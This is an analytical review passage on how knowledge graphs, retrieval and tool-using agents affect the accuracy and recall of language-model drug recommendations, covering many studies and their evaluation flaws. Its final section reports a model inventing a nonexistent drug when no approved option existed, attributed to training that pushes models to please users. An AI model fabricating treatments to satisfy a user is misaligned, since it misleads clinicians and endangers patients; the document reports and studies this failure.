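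Soman and colleagues tested KG-RAG against two other methods on 100 questions about links between diseases and genes. KG-RAG retrieved the right facts for 97 per cent of the questions, compared with 75 per cent for a method in which the model writes a database query and 61 per cent for a keyword search. When the researchers changed the names in the questions to lower case, KG-RAG stayed at 97 per cent, but the written queries failed every time because they relied on exact matches. KG-RAG also needed less than half as much text as the query method, which required a description of the whole graph in the prompt.

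The older models in the study answered more multiple-choice questions correctly with KG-RAG. Llama-2's accuracy rose from 31 to 53 per cent and GPT-4's from 68 to 74 per cent.

However, the similarity cutoff is a problem for complete drug lists. Suppose a disease has 80 connections, 40 of them to drugs. At most a quarter of the 80 can pass the cutoff, so the model receives no more than 20 drugs and recall from the graph can't exceed 0.50. Ranking by similarity works well for finding one relevant fact, but finding every suitable drug requires a query that returns all edges of the right kind.

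### Queries written by the model

Cypher is a widely used language for querying graphs. This query finds drugs for hypertension and leaves out those contraindicated in second-degree AV block:

```
MATCH (d:drug)-[:indication]->(:disease {name: "hypertension"})
WHERE NOT (d)-[:contraindication]->
          (:disease {name: "second-degree atrioventricular block"})
RETURN DISTINCT d.name
```

The first line finds every drug with an indication edge to hypertension. The next two lines remove any drug with a contraindication edge to the second condition. The last line returns the name of each remaining drug once, with no limit on the number of results.

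If the graph has no entry called "hypertension", the query returns nothing and the developer notices. But if it has no entry under the second disease name, no drug can have an edge to it, so the query removes nothing and returns every blood pressure drug, including the dangerous ones. The query also misses a warning if the graph attaches it to a broader entry such as "heart block". A safe program therefore confirms that both names exist before it runs the query, and also checks the broader conditions that include the second disease. Even then, the query can only remove drugs whose warnings are in the graph.

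*Combining LLMs and Knowledge Graphs to Reduce Hallucinations in Question Answering* (Pusch and Conrad, 2024) tested 21 models on writing Cypher queries for 50 questions about the part of PrimeKG around multiple sclerosis. GPT-4 Turbo got 47 right, GPT-4o got 40, and Llama 3 70B, the best open model, got 23. Llama 3 70B got 37 right with a prompt tailored to it. Many models handled questions that needed one edge, but only GPT-4 Turbo stayed accurate on those that needed two or three.

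The researchers illustrate the typical errors with a query for drugs contraindicated in multiple sclerosis. The query treats the disease as a biological pathway, points the contraindication arrow the wrong way and requests the drug's whole record instead of its name. Their system has a separate program that corrects all three errors before running the query. Without it, GPT-4o would have got hardly any answers right, mostly because its queries kept requesting whole records.

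A reversed arrow is the most dangerous of the three, because the query runs normally and returns nothing. The model may then report that no drugs are contraindicated. Pusch and Conrad wrote only questions that have an answer in the graph, so an empty result in their test always meant a mistake. In ordinary use, it could also mean there is nothing to find or the graph is incomplete.

### Fixed templates and DrugGPT

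A developer can avoid many of these errors by writing the query once and leaving blanks for the names. With the query above as a template, the language model would only have to supply "hypertension" and "second-degree atrioventricular block". The arrows and relations are then always right, and the developer can test the template on cases with known answers. A template answers only the kind of question it was written for, but that is a minor drawback for a common request such as this one.

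Feng and colleagues use a fixed query template to look up what type of thing the question names, such as a drug or a gene. The program finds the shortest routes from that type to the type of answer the user wants, and picks the route closest in meaning to the question. A language model then writes the full query. On 405 cancer questions, leaving out the route-finding step lowered the F1 score from 86.8 to 66.8 per cent. This score measures overlap in wording with a reference answer, so it doesn't show what share of the right drugs the system found.

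DrugGPT, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *A collaborative large language model for drug analysis*, also restricts the kinds of information a model can retrieve. It uses three language models. The first identifies the symptoms, diseases and drugs in the question. The second chooses from 13 fixed categories of knowledge, such as dosage or interactions, and extracts the relevant facts. The third writes the answer and is instructed to use only those facts and link to their sources. The facts come from Drugs.com, PubMed and the UK National Health Service website.

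The second model relies on a graph of diseases, symptoms and drugs. Each disease has a description of its symptoms and each drug a description of what it treats. For every drug that can treat a disease, the program calculates a weight from the similarity of the two descriptions:

```
weight of a drug = exp(its similarity / 0.1)
                   / sum of exp(similarity / 0.1) over the disease's drugs
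```

Dividing by 0.1 exaggerates small differences, so a drug with a similarity of 0.8 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with 0.7. The graph then keeps only the five most similar drugs for each disease. A closer match between descriptions doesn't make a drug more effective, and a drug with many uses may be left out because its description mentions many other diseases. Five is also well below the average of 12.6 drugs per disease in PharmacotherapyDB. DrugGPT can still find other drugs in the text attached to the graph.

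Zhou and colleagues tested whether DrugGPT could list all suitable drugs for the patients in 500 real conversations with doctors:

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 4.7% | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4 | 11.2% | 19.0% | 14.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 17.2% | 24.4% | 20.2% |
| DrugGPT | 35.3% | 48.3% | 40.8% |

DrugGPT's recall was three times GPT-4's, but it still missed almost two thirds of the drugs in the reference lists. Those lists contain what the doctor in each conversation recommended, so a different but equally suitable drug counts as an error. The closest comparison is with ChatGPT, because DrugGPT uses a base model of the same size and family. But DrugGPT has different prompts and extra training as well as access to facts, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the graph.

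Some of DrugGPT's other results are partly circular. For example, it scored 93.5 per cent on a test of which drugs interact with a COVID-19 vaccine, 37 points more than GPT-4, but the test's correct answers came from Drugs.com, one of DrugGPT's sources.

### Agents that call tools

An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses a tool, such as a database query, calls it, and uses the result to choose its next step. TxAgent, a fine-tuned version of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, has 211 tools. Most are fixed queries to openFDA, to a database of symptoms, or to Open Targets, a database of links between diseases and proteins. A second model suggests suitable tools at each step, so the prompt doesn't have to describe all 211.

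In an example from Gao and colleagues, TxAgent answers the question about AV block by first calling a tool that finds drugs by indication, which returns ten drugs for hypertension. It then searches the labels for contraindications that mention "AV block", removes two of the drugs and describes the other eight. TxAgent considers only these ten, whereas the Cypher query would have started from every hypertension drug in the graph. Its text search can also miss a label that says "heart block".

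The loop lets the agent recover from a failed query, whereas a fixed template would stop at the first result. When TxAgent looked for a drug for a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, it first searched for drugs by their use in children and found nothing relevant. It then looked up the candidate drug by name and found that the label allows use from the age of six.

The main test has 3,168 questions drawn from the labels of drugs approved in 2024, after the model's training data ended. The researchers also replaced the drug names with brand names, generic names or descriptions:

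| Test | TxAgent | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original names, with options | 93.8% | 76.4% |
| Original names, no options at first | 92.1% | 66.3% |
| Generic names | 93.7% | 77.3% |
| Brand names | 93.6% | about 70% |
| Descriptions instead of names | 56.5% | 48.2% |

Gao and colleagues report the variance of GPT-4o's results across different names, and the figure of about 70 per cent for brand names follows from that variance and the other two scores. TxAgent's results hardly change because its tools search the brand and generic fields of the label together. The tools do the entity linking, so the model doesn't have to match the two names itself. When the question describes the drug instead of naming it, the tools have no name to look up. An answer in that test counts only if the system also identifies the drug, and TxAgent identified it 60.1 per cent of the time.

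The test answers come from the same drug labels that TxAgent's tools search. When GPT-4o replaced the tools and answered their queries from memory, TxAgent's accuracy fell from 93.8 to 72.7 per cent, so the label text accounts for much of the gain. On 456 further questions about choosing a treatment, asked without answer options, TxAgent scored 75.0 per cent and GPT-4o scored 61.4 per cent. None of these scores measures recall, because each question has a single right answer.

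Access to tools is not enough. Two other models built on Llama 3.1 8B had the same 211 tools but failed to give a valid answer to more than half of the questions. They often repeated the same call until they reached the step limit. TxAgent had learned from 85,340 worked examples of multi-step tool use. Without the written reasoning between calls, its accuracy dropped to 71.5 per cent.

Current general-purpose models need no such training. Bellucci and colleagues, from the group that built KG-RAG, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 a tool that describes SPOKE's structure and another that runs the Cypher queries the model writes. On 306 multiple-choice questions about genes and diseases, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 75.2 to 90.2 per cent and Claude's from 80.7 to 87.6. Accuracy on true-or-false questions did not improve. With the graph, each model also got about 6 per cent of the multiple-choice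 questions wrong that it had answered correctly from memory.

The researchers also set 100 research tasks that used hospital records. Access to SPOKE raised both models' average scores, but it lowered GPT-5.5's score on 22 tasks and Claude's on 15. The recurring causes were badly built queries and mistakes in handling medical vocabularies.

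## Handing the evidence to the model with the patient's record

Even when a graph contains the right edge and a query returns it, the answer may leave it out. A program may shorten a long list to save space, or a search may return one useful passage among fifteen useless ones. The model may not use a fact that is in its prompt. Or the graph may contain a warning about "kidney disease" while the patient's record has only a blood test result, with nothing to connect the two.

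*Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested for most of these failures. Its system, MM-KG, turns a patient's diagnoses, test results, scans and reports into a graph and links it to PrimeKG. Most of the patients come from MIMIC-IV, a collection of records from a Boston hospital. In the main tests, Qwen3.5-35B, a mid-sized open-weight model, answered yes or no without reasoning first.

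### Complete and shortened lists

Du and colleagues first asked general questions about drugs, such as whether a drug has a particular side effect. For 720 of these questions, they compared a prompt containing at most 12 edges from PrimeKG to one containing the complete list. Sensitivity is the share of true links the model confirmed, specificity is the share of false links it rejected, and balanced accuracy is the average of the two.

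| Edges in the prompt | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 12 | 0.483 | 0.953 | 0.718 |
| Complete list | 0.911 | 0.914 | 0.913 |

With the short lists, the model missed more than half of the true links, apparently because it treated anything missing from the list as false. Drugs in PrimeKG have a median of 43 side effects and as many as 338, so when the right answer was yes, a list of 12 left out the relevant side effect 78 per cent of the time. On side effects, the model scored 0.642 with the short list and 0.725 with no list, so the incomplete evidence made it get some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the list.

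Warning the model that the evidence might be incomplete raised the score by 0.142 on one of the three kinds of question and had no effect on the other two. The remedy is to supply the whole list. If the list is too long for the prompt, the program can look up only the pair in the question.

This is a reason to worry about systems that keep only the best few edges, such as DrugGPT with its five drugs per disease.

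Complete lists helped with all eight kinds of fact that Du and colleagues tested, but by very different amounts. Four of them show the range:

| Kind of fact | No edges | Complete edges | Edges from another question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraindications | 0.537 | 0.958 | 0.525 |
| Drugs that share a target | 0.575 | 0.975 | 0.504 |
| Drug classes | 0.667 | 0.871 | 0.604 |
| Indications | 0.925 | 0.988 | 0.696 |

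Without help, the model correctly identified most indications but did little better than chance on contraindications, the same pattern that Rayeed and colleagues found in smaller models. Giving it edges from the wrong question lowered its score on indications from 0.925 to 0.696, so irrelevant facts can make a model miss questions it would otherwise get right.

Because both the questions and the evidence come from PrimeKG, the rise from 0.537 to 0.958 shows that the model can read a list, not that its answers are medically correct. Some of PrimeKG's edges are wrong. For example, it lists fondaparinux, a blood thinner, as contraindicated in heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a dangerous reaction to another blood thinner, although doctors commonly use it to treat that condition.

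To look for more such errors, Du and colleagues compared PrimeKG with prescriptions from 183,950 hospital admissions. Doctors prescribed drugs much more often to patients with a matching indication, but overall they did not avoid the drugs PrimeKG lists as contraindicated. The researchers found 649 contraindications that doctors consistently respected and 1,817 that prescribing consistently contradicted. Not all of the 1,817 are errors, because doctors sometimes accept a risk when they have no better drug, and very sick patients receive more drugs of every kind. When the researchers gave the model these contraindications, it followed the doubtful ones about as much as the ones doctors respected.

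### Linking a warning to the patient

One test question is about an 83-year-old woman in intensive care who is taking the antibiotic vancomycin. Her record has no coded diagnoses. Her creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, is 4.3 to 4.4 mg/dL, which points to severe kidney impairment. PrimeKG lists kidney disease as a contraindication for vancomycin. Reaching PrimeKG's answer requires both the blood test and the drug's list of contraindications.

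Given only her basic record, the model put the probability that vancomycin was contraindicated at 1 per cent. Adding her test results and scan reports raised this to 3 per cent, adding only the drug's list instead lowered it to less than 1 per cent, and adding both raised it to 65 per cent.

Du and colleagues ran the same comparison on 3,200 questions. For half of them the correct answer was yes, and each of these was paired with a question whose correct answer was no, about a different drug that the same patient was taking.

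| Added to the basic record | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.501 |
| Test results and reports | 0.498 |
| The drug's list from PrimeKG | 0.532 |
| Both | 0.651 |

The interaction measures how much more the patient's results are worth once the model also has the drug's list:

```
interaction = (both − list only) − (results only − nothing)
            = (0.651 − 0.532)    − (0.498 − 0.501)
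            = 0.122
```

The pattern was the same among volunteers in an Alzheimer's study. Accuracy rose from 0.500 to 0.786 with both kinds of evidence, though that test had only 70 questions.

In an early draft of this test, the safe drugs often had no list in PrimeKG, so the model could have answered no whenever the list was missing. The lists for the contraindicated drugs were also about three times as long as those for the safe drugs. To make the test fair, the researchers fixed both problems by choosing safe drugs with lists of similar length.

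An accuracy of 0.651 is still poor when guessing scores 0.5. The model did better when a radiology report named the condition (0.751) than when it had to recognize the condition from laboratory values (0.636). The researchers used fixed cutoffs, such as creatinine above 2.0, to decide which patients had a failing organ, but gave the model only the numbers. A hospital could apply the same cutoffs and write "severe kidney impairment" in the prompt, so that the model wouldn't have to interpret the numbers.

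In 29.9 per cent of 28,582 intensive care stays, test results showed an organ problem that was missing from the coded diagnoses, while the patient was taking a drug that PrimeKG lists as contraindicated for it. A program that checks only diagnosis codes would therefore often lack the diagnosis it needs to trigger a warning. The figure doesn't measure prescribing errors, because doctors often give vancomycin to patients with weak kidneys at an adjusted dose, and many of PrimeKG's contraindications are doubtful.

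Coded diagnoses can fail to link too. Hospitals have used two versions of the international diagnosis codes, and 21 codes in the MIMIC-IV data have different meanings in the two versions. E8341 means a transport accident in one and too much magnesium in the blood in the other, so a program that ignores the version can assign a patient the wrong diagnosis. Even after separating the versions, Du and colleagues could link only 80.5 per cent of the disease entries to a standard concept. The remaining entries can't be matched to warnings in the graph.

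### Deleting the decisive edge

A longer prompt might improve answers for reasons unrelated to the facts in it. To rule this out, Du and colleagues gave the model five drugs that a patient had received, only one of which PrimeKG connected to a problem in the patient's record. The model had to rank that drug first. They then changed only the graph facts. The test covered 1,244 patients, and guessing would score 0.200.

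| Graph facts in the prompt | Right drug ranked first |
|---|---|
| Correct lists | 0.575 |
| Correct lists without the decisive edge | 0.299 |
| Another drug's list in place of the right drug's | 0.237 |
| Lists shuffled among the five drugs | 0.185 |
| None, and no test results | 0.293 |

Removing a single edge while leaving the rest of the text unchanged eliminated the whole gain. The improvement therefore came from the fact in that edge, not from a better prompt or the presence of medical text. Few grounding studies include a check like this, though it is easy to run.

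The same test exposed a weakness in a version of GraphCare, a rival method that trains a neural network on patient graphs. It ranked the right drug first 60.9 per cent of the time, slightly more often than MM-KG, but its score rose to 64.5 per cent when the researchers removed the patient's data. It had learned which drugs tend to be the answer, whoever the patient is. On the 598 questions where that shortcut fails, it scored 37.5 per cent and MM-KG scored 58.2 per cent.

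Checking citations is a weaker test than deleting edges. In the Alzheimer's data, the model cited the decisive edge for 53 of the 57 contraindicated drugs. After the researchers deleted that edge, the model never cited it, but for 48 of the 57 it cited another edge from the list. Every cited edge existed, so a reader who checked only for that would have missed the problem.

The Alzheimer's task may also not need a language model, because the patients' conditions were already linked to PrimeKG. A simple program that looked up each drug and condition scored 0.956, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.859 with the same graph and the patient's record. Once the conditions are in standard form, ordinary code can check for contraindications, and the model is more useful for getting them into that form.

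### Facts the model does not use

In a further test, Du and colleagues tallied the reasons the model missed contraindications and other links between a patient and a drug. The table covers 1,199 questions where the right answer was yes.

| What the program supplied | Median tokens | Decisive facts missing | Facts present, answer wrong | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the decisive facts | 660 | 4 | 251 | 944 |
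| MM-KG's selection | 1,206 | 4 | 442 | 753 |
| Similarity search | 8,157 | 305 | 263 | 631 |
| As much as fits in about 32,000 tokens | 32,420 | 22 | 463 | 714 |

The last column shows what remains after subtracting the two kinds of failure. MM-KG almost always supplied the decisive facts, but the model used them only 63 per cent of the time. When given only those facts, it used them 79 per cent of the time. The 79 per cent is an upper limit for this model that no real system could reach, because choosing only the decisive facts requires knowing the answer. Retrieval was nearly perfect here, and most of the loss came at use, the last of the four steps in the recall formula.

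Filling the prompt with everything available rarely left out the needed facts, but it produced fewer right answers than MM-KG's much shorter selection. Even parts of the patient's record that look relevant can lower the score. In the five-drug test, leaving out the list of current medications raised it from 0.575 to 0.611.

Letting the model query the graph itself solves some of these problems and creates others. On questions that needed one edge between a drug and a protein, an older Qwen model scored 0.760 from memory, 0.370 with a fixed set of edges that always included the right one, and 0.920 when it could run its own searches. The 0.370 is worse than guessing. Du and colleagues warn that cut-off outputs affected some of their earlier runs, so the exact figure deserves little weight. When the question needed two edges, the model's score with its own searches fell to 0.670. It confirmed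 only 34 per cent of the true links, often because it treated a failed search as proof that no link existed.

Qwen3.5-35B had to answer in a single word. A stronger model that can first write down "creatinine 4.3, so kidney failure, which is on the list" would probably lose fewer facts at this step, but Du and colleagues did not test one.

### Irrelevant passages

Searching text returns more irrelevant material than querying a graph. Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts make 80,502 judgments on answers that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B gave with and without the top 16 passages from a search. Only 22 per cent of the passages were relevant, and 31 per cent of the questions had no relevant passages.

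The models were also poor at selecting the relevant passages. GPT-4o cited 49 per cent of the relevant passages it received, and Llama cited 27 per cent. Of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, 41 per cent were relevant, compared with 43 per cent for Llama.

With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that had no factual errors fell from 68 to 62 per cent, and Llama's fell from 39.5 to 38.5 per cent. Llama's coverage of the essential facts also fell by 5.4 percentage points, while GPT-4o's barely changed. Llama's losses were largest for facts that the search had failed to find. Llama included 51.3 per cent of these without retrieval and 44.8 per cent with it, so it left out facts it would otherwise have included, as Qwen did with its shortened lists.

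In two cases, retrieval gave GPT-4o a real number from a different context. One patient asked for the safest amount of Advil, a brand of ibuprofen, to take at one time. GPT-4o answered 400 mg, probably because several of the retrieved studies had used that as a standard dose, which doesn't make it the safest one. In the other case, a passage gave 25 ng/mL as the upper limit for the hormone prolactin, and GPT-4o called a patient's level of 28 abnormal. Without the passage, it had correctly judged that level normal.

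Standard retrieval appears not to have helped GPT-4o, but the drop of 6 points is not firm evidence of harm. With 200 questions, the drop is probably within the margin of error, and the experts agreed only moderately on what counted as factual. Other studies are more favorable to retrieval on average. *RAG-X* (2026) cites meta-analyses in which retrieval multiplied the odds of success by 1.35, which would raise a model from 60 to 67 per cent correct.

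Kim and colleagues then tried two fixes. They trained a small model on the experts' judgments to filter out irrelevant passages. They also had the language model answer the question from memory, then searched with that answer instead of the question. On one set of exam questions, searching with the answer raised the share of passages that the filter classed as relevant from 13 to 32 per cent.

Neither fix worked reliably alone, but together they raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 points over the model without retrieval. These are the best results from tests with six different numbers of passages. Ordinary retrieval accounted for most of the 12-point gain. With 32 passages, it raised Llama's score on that set from 52.8 to 62.0 per cent, and adding the fixes raised it to 64.8. On another set, ordinary retrieval lowered the score from 67.2 to 66.0 per cent, and adding the fixes raised it to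 76.2. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the two hardest sets and nothing on the three where it already scored above 85 per cent.

The filter would be risky for a question that asks for every suitable drug, because even after training it kept only about two thirds of the relevant passages. That may do little harm when several passages support the same answer, but the filter has roughly a one in three chance of dropping a drug that appears in only one passage.

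### Choosing an antibiotic

Listing the drugs that treat pneumonia is easier than choosing one for a particular patient, whose kidneys, age and likely infection all matter. *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* (2026) tested this on 331 patients from two Beijing hospitals. The system gives the model three kinds of help along with the patient's record:

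- the five most similar earlier patients and the antibiotics they received
- facts from a graph of 1,637 entities and 2,077 relations, built from treatment guidelines
- rules that doctors wrote, for example on kidney function and on drugs that should not go together

Two experienced respiratory physicians decided on the right antibiotics for each patient. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3 on 70 test patients:

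| Help given to the model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.477 | 0.538 | 0.491 |
| Similar cases | 0.599 | 0.714 | 0.625 |
| Guideline graph | 0.630 | 0.705 | 0.645 |
| Rules | 0.810 | 0.693 | 0.723 |
| Cases and graph | 0.748 | 0.795 | 0.743 |
| Graph and rules | 0.806 | 0.691 | 0.716 |
| Cases and rules | 0.845 | 0.774 | 0.784 |
| All three | 0.843 | 0.812 | 0.811 |

The graph alone raised F1 by 0.154. Adding it to the rules brought no further gain, and adding it to the rules and similar cases together raised F1 by only 0.027, which could easily be due to chance with 70 patients. The graph and the rules probably contain much of the same advice, and the rules state it more directly. The rules helped precision most, because they exclude drugs. The similar cases were the best addition to the rules.

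Recall also depends on the model. With all three kinds of help, GPT-4o found 91.4 per cent of the reference antibiotics, up from 35.0 per cent with none, while DeepSeek-V3 found 81.2 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 named fewer wrong antibiotics, however, so its F1 was higher.

At the second hospital, which supplied no cases or training data, DeepSeek-V3's F1 rose from 0.416 to 0.861 with the full system. This is encouraging, but the task was easier there because quinolones, a single class of antibiotic, made up 72 per cent of the prescriptions. A program that always recommended the most common quinolone might also have scored well, but the researchers compared their system only with language models. They acknowledge that the prompt may also have influenced the results, because it listed the available drugs in order of how often doctors use them.

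Doctors reviewed 45 of the system's errors and judged 43 safe but not the best choice, and the other two potentially unsafe. In both unsafe cases, the system had not taken enough account of the patient's liver or kidney function, although the model's prompt included those test results and the rules about them.

### Checking a prescription after the doctor writes it

A system can also leave the choice of drugs to the doctor and check it for problems afterwards. This narrows the task, because the drugs to look up are already known. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a checker, PharmGraph-Auditor. It stores doses and other numerical limits in tables, and interactions and drug families in a graph.

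A language model first breaks the check into small tasks, such as "check the dose". The program then uses fixed rules to write the database queries, so the model can't reverse a relationship in the graph or invent a column. If a drug has dozens of dosing rules, the program picks the one that best fits the patient. For a 65-year-old with weak kidneys, it looks first for a rule covering both age and kidney function, then for one covering any kidney impairment, and only then for the standard adult dose. Finally, the model writes a report that quotes the source. If a dosing rule depends on kidney function and the record has no kidney test, the report flags the missing test instead of giving a verdict.

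The researchers tested the checker on 100 real hospital prescriptions, with five checks on each. A senior pharmacist found problems in 37 of the 500 checks with the help of the database. The numbers of problems and false alarms below follow from the precision and recall that Zhu and colleagues report:

| Checker | Problems found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist from memory | 17 | 0 | 100% | 45.9% |
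| Hospital's older rule system | 25 | 23 | 52.1% | 67.6% |
| PharmGraph-Auditor | 26 | 9 | 74.3% | 70.3% |

PharmGraph-Auditor found only one more problem than the rule system the hospital has maintained for over 20 years, but it raised 14 fewer false alarms. That difference matters more, because pharmacists who see too many false alarms start to ignore valid warnings. Many of PharmGraph-Auditor's false alarms concerned drugs without a listed reason. For example, it questioned saline, which hospitals routinely use to dissolve drugs and flush tubes, because the package leaflet doesn't list these uses as indications.

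The comparison is biased toward PharmGraph-Auditor. The same pharmacist did both the review from memory and the review that set the correct answers. For the second review, the pharmacist used the system's own database, and so could easily have left out problems that the database doesn't cover.

The full system had an F1 of 0.864 on more than 1,000 invented prescriptions with deliberate errors. A model that read the whole package leaflet scored 0.656, and a model with no leaflet scored 0.449. Another language model wrote the errors from the leaflets, so this is mainly a test of finding the right line in a known text. The result supports the earlier finding that a few well-chosen facts work better than a full document.

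### Past prescriptions as the standard

Expert reviewers are expensive, so many researchers count a drug as correct if a doctor prescribed it. In *TreatRAG*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave small models the records of similar patients from MIMIC-IV as examples, then compared the models' suggestions with the patients' actual prescriptions. F1 rose from 0.23 to 0.54 for BioMistral, a medical model. Some of that gain probably came from learning the format. The models had to answer in codes for groups of drugs, and the share of BioMistral's entries that were not valid codes fell from 73 per cent without examples to 33 per cent with them.

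A higher score of this kind means that a system predicts doctors' choices better, but the drugs it names aren't necessarily more appropriate. Suppose four antibiotics would suit a patient and the doctor prescribed one of them. A system that names all four gets a precision of 0.25, because the other three count as mistakes. A system that names only the doctor's choice gets perfect precision and recall, although it found just one of the four suitable drugs. Scores based on prescriptions therefore can't measure what share of the suitable drugs a system finds.

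Doctors make mistakes, and a system that learns from their prescriptions can learn those mistakes too. In the hospital that Zhu and colleagues studied, 7.4 per cent of the checks found a problem. Prescribing also differs between hospitals. Quinolones made up 40 per cent of antibiotics in one of the two pneumonia hospitals and 72 per cent in the other, and the prescriptions alone don't show how much of that gap is due to differences between the patients and how much to local preference.

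The problem is worse when past prescriptions also define what is safe. In *RES-MR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recommend drugs using PrimeKG, with a personal risk limit for each patient. They set the limit by measuring how closely the patient's earlier drugs resemble drugs contraindicated for that patient. A patient whose previous doctors took more risks therefore gets a higher limit, even if those risks were unwise.

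RES-MR's explanations have a similar weakness. To create training examples, the researchers gave GPT-5 each patient's record and the drugs the doctor had prescribed, then asked for the reasoning behind the prescription. GPT-5 could write a plausible justification for a poor prescription as easily as for a good one, and RES-MR learned from both.

Disagreement with a database doesn't prove that a prescription was wrong either, as saline and fondaparinux show. In the pneumonia study, two physicians reviewed each patient's record and the original orders before deciding which antibiotics were right. This can remove clear errors, but physicians who have seen the original order may be inclined to keep it, and the researchers say that the physicians' answers are not an absolute standard. Specialists could instead list every acceptable drug for each patient without seeing the order, but that would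 take much more of their time.

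## Comparing drug answers with and without a database

To measure what a database adds to a model's drug answers, researchers run the same test with and without its facts in the prompt and change nothing else. A third run supplies the same facts as ordinary prose, and separates two possible gains:

```
gain from the facts     = score with prose   − score with nothing
gain from the structure = score with records − score with the same facts as prose
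```

Few studies that compare answers with and without a database keep everything else fixed. Joy and Su (2025), in *Federated Knowledge Retrieval Elevates Large Language Model Performance on Biomedical Benchmarks*, ran GPT-4o with and without facts from a graph. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero so that chance would not affect the answers. But they wrote separate instructions for the two runs, so part of any difference could come from the wording. *Enhancing pancreatic cancer staging with large language models* gave both versions of its system the same reference material, so that only the retrieval program differed. That study is about cancer stages, but its design would work equally well for drugs.

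The model also needs a fair chance of succeeding without the source. In *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models to Recommend Head and Neck Cancer*, GPT-4 had to pick suitable clinical trials for 178 patients from the 56 available at one cancer center. With retrieval, its recall was 100 per cent and its precision 63 per cent. Without it, both were zero, because GPT-4 had no information about which trials the center was running. The improvement shows that retrieval works, but not that GPT-4 lacked medical knowledge. The same caution applies to any test of what a particular database contains.

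### Matching cancer drugs to biomarkers

The best comparison of all three conditions comes from precision oncology, where doctors choose a drug based on a biomarker, a measurable feature of the tumor such as a mutation. In *A context-augmented large language model for accurate precision oncology medicine recommendations*, Jun, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to the Molecular Oncology Almanac (MOAlmanac), a database that links biomarkers and cancer types to approved drugs. Experts update it monthly or quarterly. The model was GPT-4o, according to Dougherty's article *Dana-Farber Researchers Create Experimental AI-based Oncologist's Assistant*, published by the team's cancer institute.

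The study's first preprint, *Implementing a context-augmented large language model to guide precision cancer medicine*, covers 234 therapy-biomarker pairs. The model alone was 54 to 69 per cent accurate. With an unstructured version of the database it reached 73 to 85 per cent, and with structured records 91 to 99 per cent. If the low ends of these ranges correspond to each other, and the high ends do too, structuring the data helped almost as much as providing it. Providing it would have added 16 to 19 percentage points, and structuring it another 14 to 18.

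Structure also raised precision from 49.0 to 79.9 per cent and F1 from 55.7 to 84.4 per cent. With unstructured text, about half of the therapies the model named were wrong. Recall follows from the other two scores:

```
recall          = F1 × precision / (2 × precision − F1)
with plain text = 0.557 × 0.490 / (0.980 − 0.557) = 0.65
with records    = 0.844 × 0.799 / (1.598 − 0.844) = 0.89
```

This holds only if all three scores come from the same pooled counts. If the team averaged them over questions, the true recall could be quite different.

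Records probably help because each one lists one drug, one biomarker and one cancer in separate fields. A passage of text can mention several drugs, cancers and earlier treatments close together, and the model has to work out which belong to each other. But whoever turns text into records also decides what to leave out, so records usually contain less irrelevant information, which could also explain the gain. Researchers could test whether the structure itself helps by rewriting the records as plain sentences and running the model on those.

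The preprint reports accuracy as exact and partial matches, not as recall. In scoring of this kind, an exact match usually means that the answer gives the same therapies as the reference list and no others, while a partial match needs only some overlap. An answer that names two of three correct drugs plus a wrong one fails the exact test and passes the partial one, and its recall and precision are both 0.67. The two rules can produce very different scores. Brown and colleagues cite a study of cancer treatment in which every GPT-3.5 response included at least one recommendation that agreed with the guidelines, but 34.3 per cent also included at least one that did not. A lenient partial rule would give GPT-3.5 a score of 100 per cent, and an exact rule would give it at most 65.7 per cent.

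The published paper reports up to 95 per cent accuracy on synthetic queries and 93 per cent on queries from practicing oncologists. The preprint reported 75 to 94 per cent on the oncologists' queries, with a precision of 91.67 per cent. With only about 100 of these queries, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the published 93 per cent runs from about 86 to 97, which is too wide to show whether the system does slightly worse or slightly better on real questions than on synthetic ones.

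It is less clear how much the database contributed to the published result. Dougherty gives GPT-4o's accuracy without the database as 85.9 to 89.3 per cent, depending on the complexity of the prompt. The published system's 95 per cent is only 6 to 9 points higher, whereas the gain in the preprint was 30 points or more. The higher baseline could be due to better prompts, a more lenient scoring rule or a mistake in the article. The published abstract gives no figure for the model alone. Comparing the preprint's 54 per cent with the published 95 per cent mixes two versions of the experiment and probably overstates the database's contribution.

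The 234 pairs probably come from MOAlmanac itself, in which case the test measures how faithfully the model reproduces the database. Doctors' choices can differ from it. According to Dana-Farber, MOAlmanac suggested a median of two therapies per patient in an earlier trial and identified the treatment that patients received in 47 per cent of cases. The database wasn't necessarily wrong in the other cases, since a doctor may have good reasons to choose something else, but a model that agrees with it 95 per cent of the time may agree with oncologists less often.

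### When no drug is approved

When the system found no approved drug for a patient, it sometimes invented one. Eliezer Van Allen, who leads the group, told Dougherty that developers tend to train models to please the user, which pushes the models to give an answer. Jun then made the model less "creative", and it began to report that there was no approved option.

The setting she changed was probably the temperature. A model gives each possible next word a score, and the temperature determines how strongly it favors the highest one. Treating whole replies as if they were single words makes the effect easy to see:

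```
probability of a reply = exp(its score / temperature)
                         / sum of exp(score / temperature) over all replies
```

Lowering a model's temperature makes it choose its highest-scoring answer more often, even when that answer is an invented drug. Suppose "no approved drug" scores 2 and an invented drug scores 1. The model gives the invented drug 27 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and less than 1 per cent of the time at 0.2. If the scores are swapped, the same change in temperature raises the rate from 73 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

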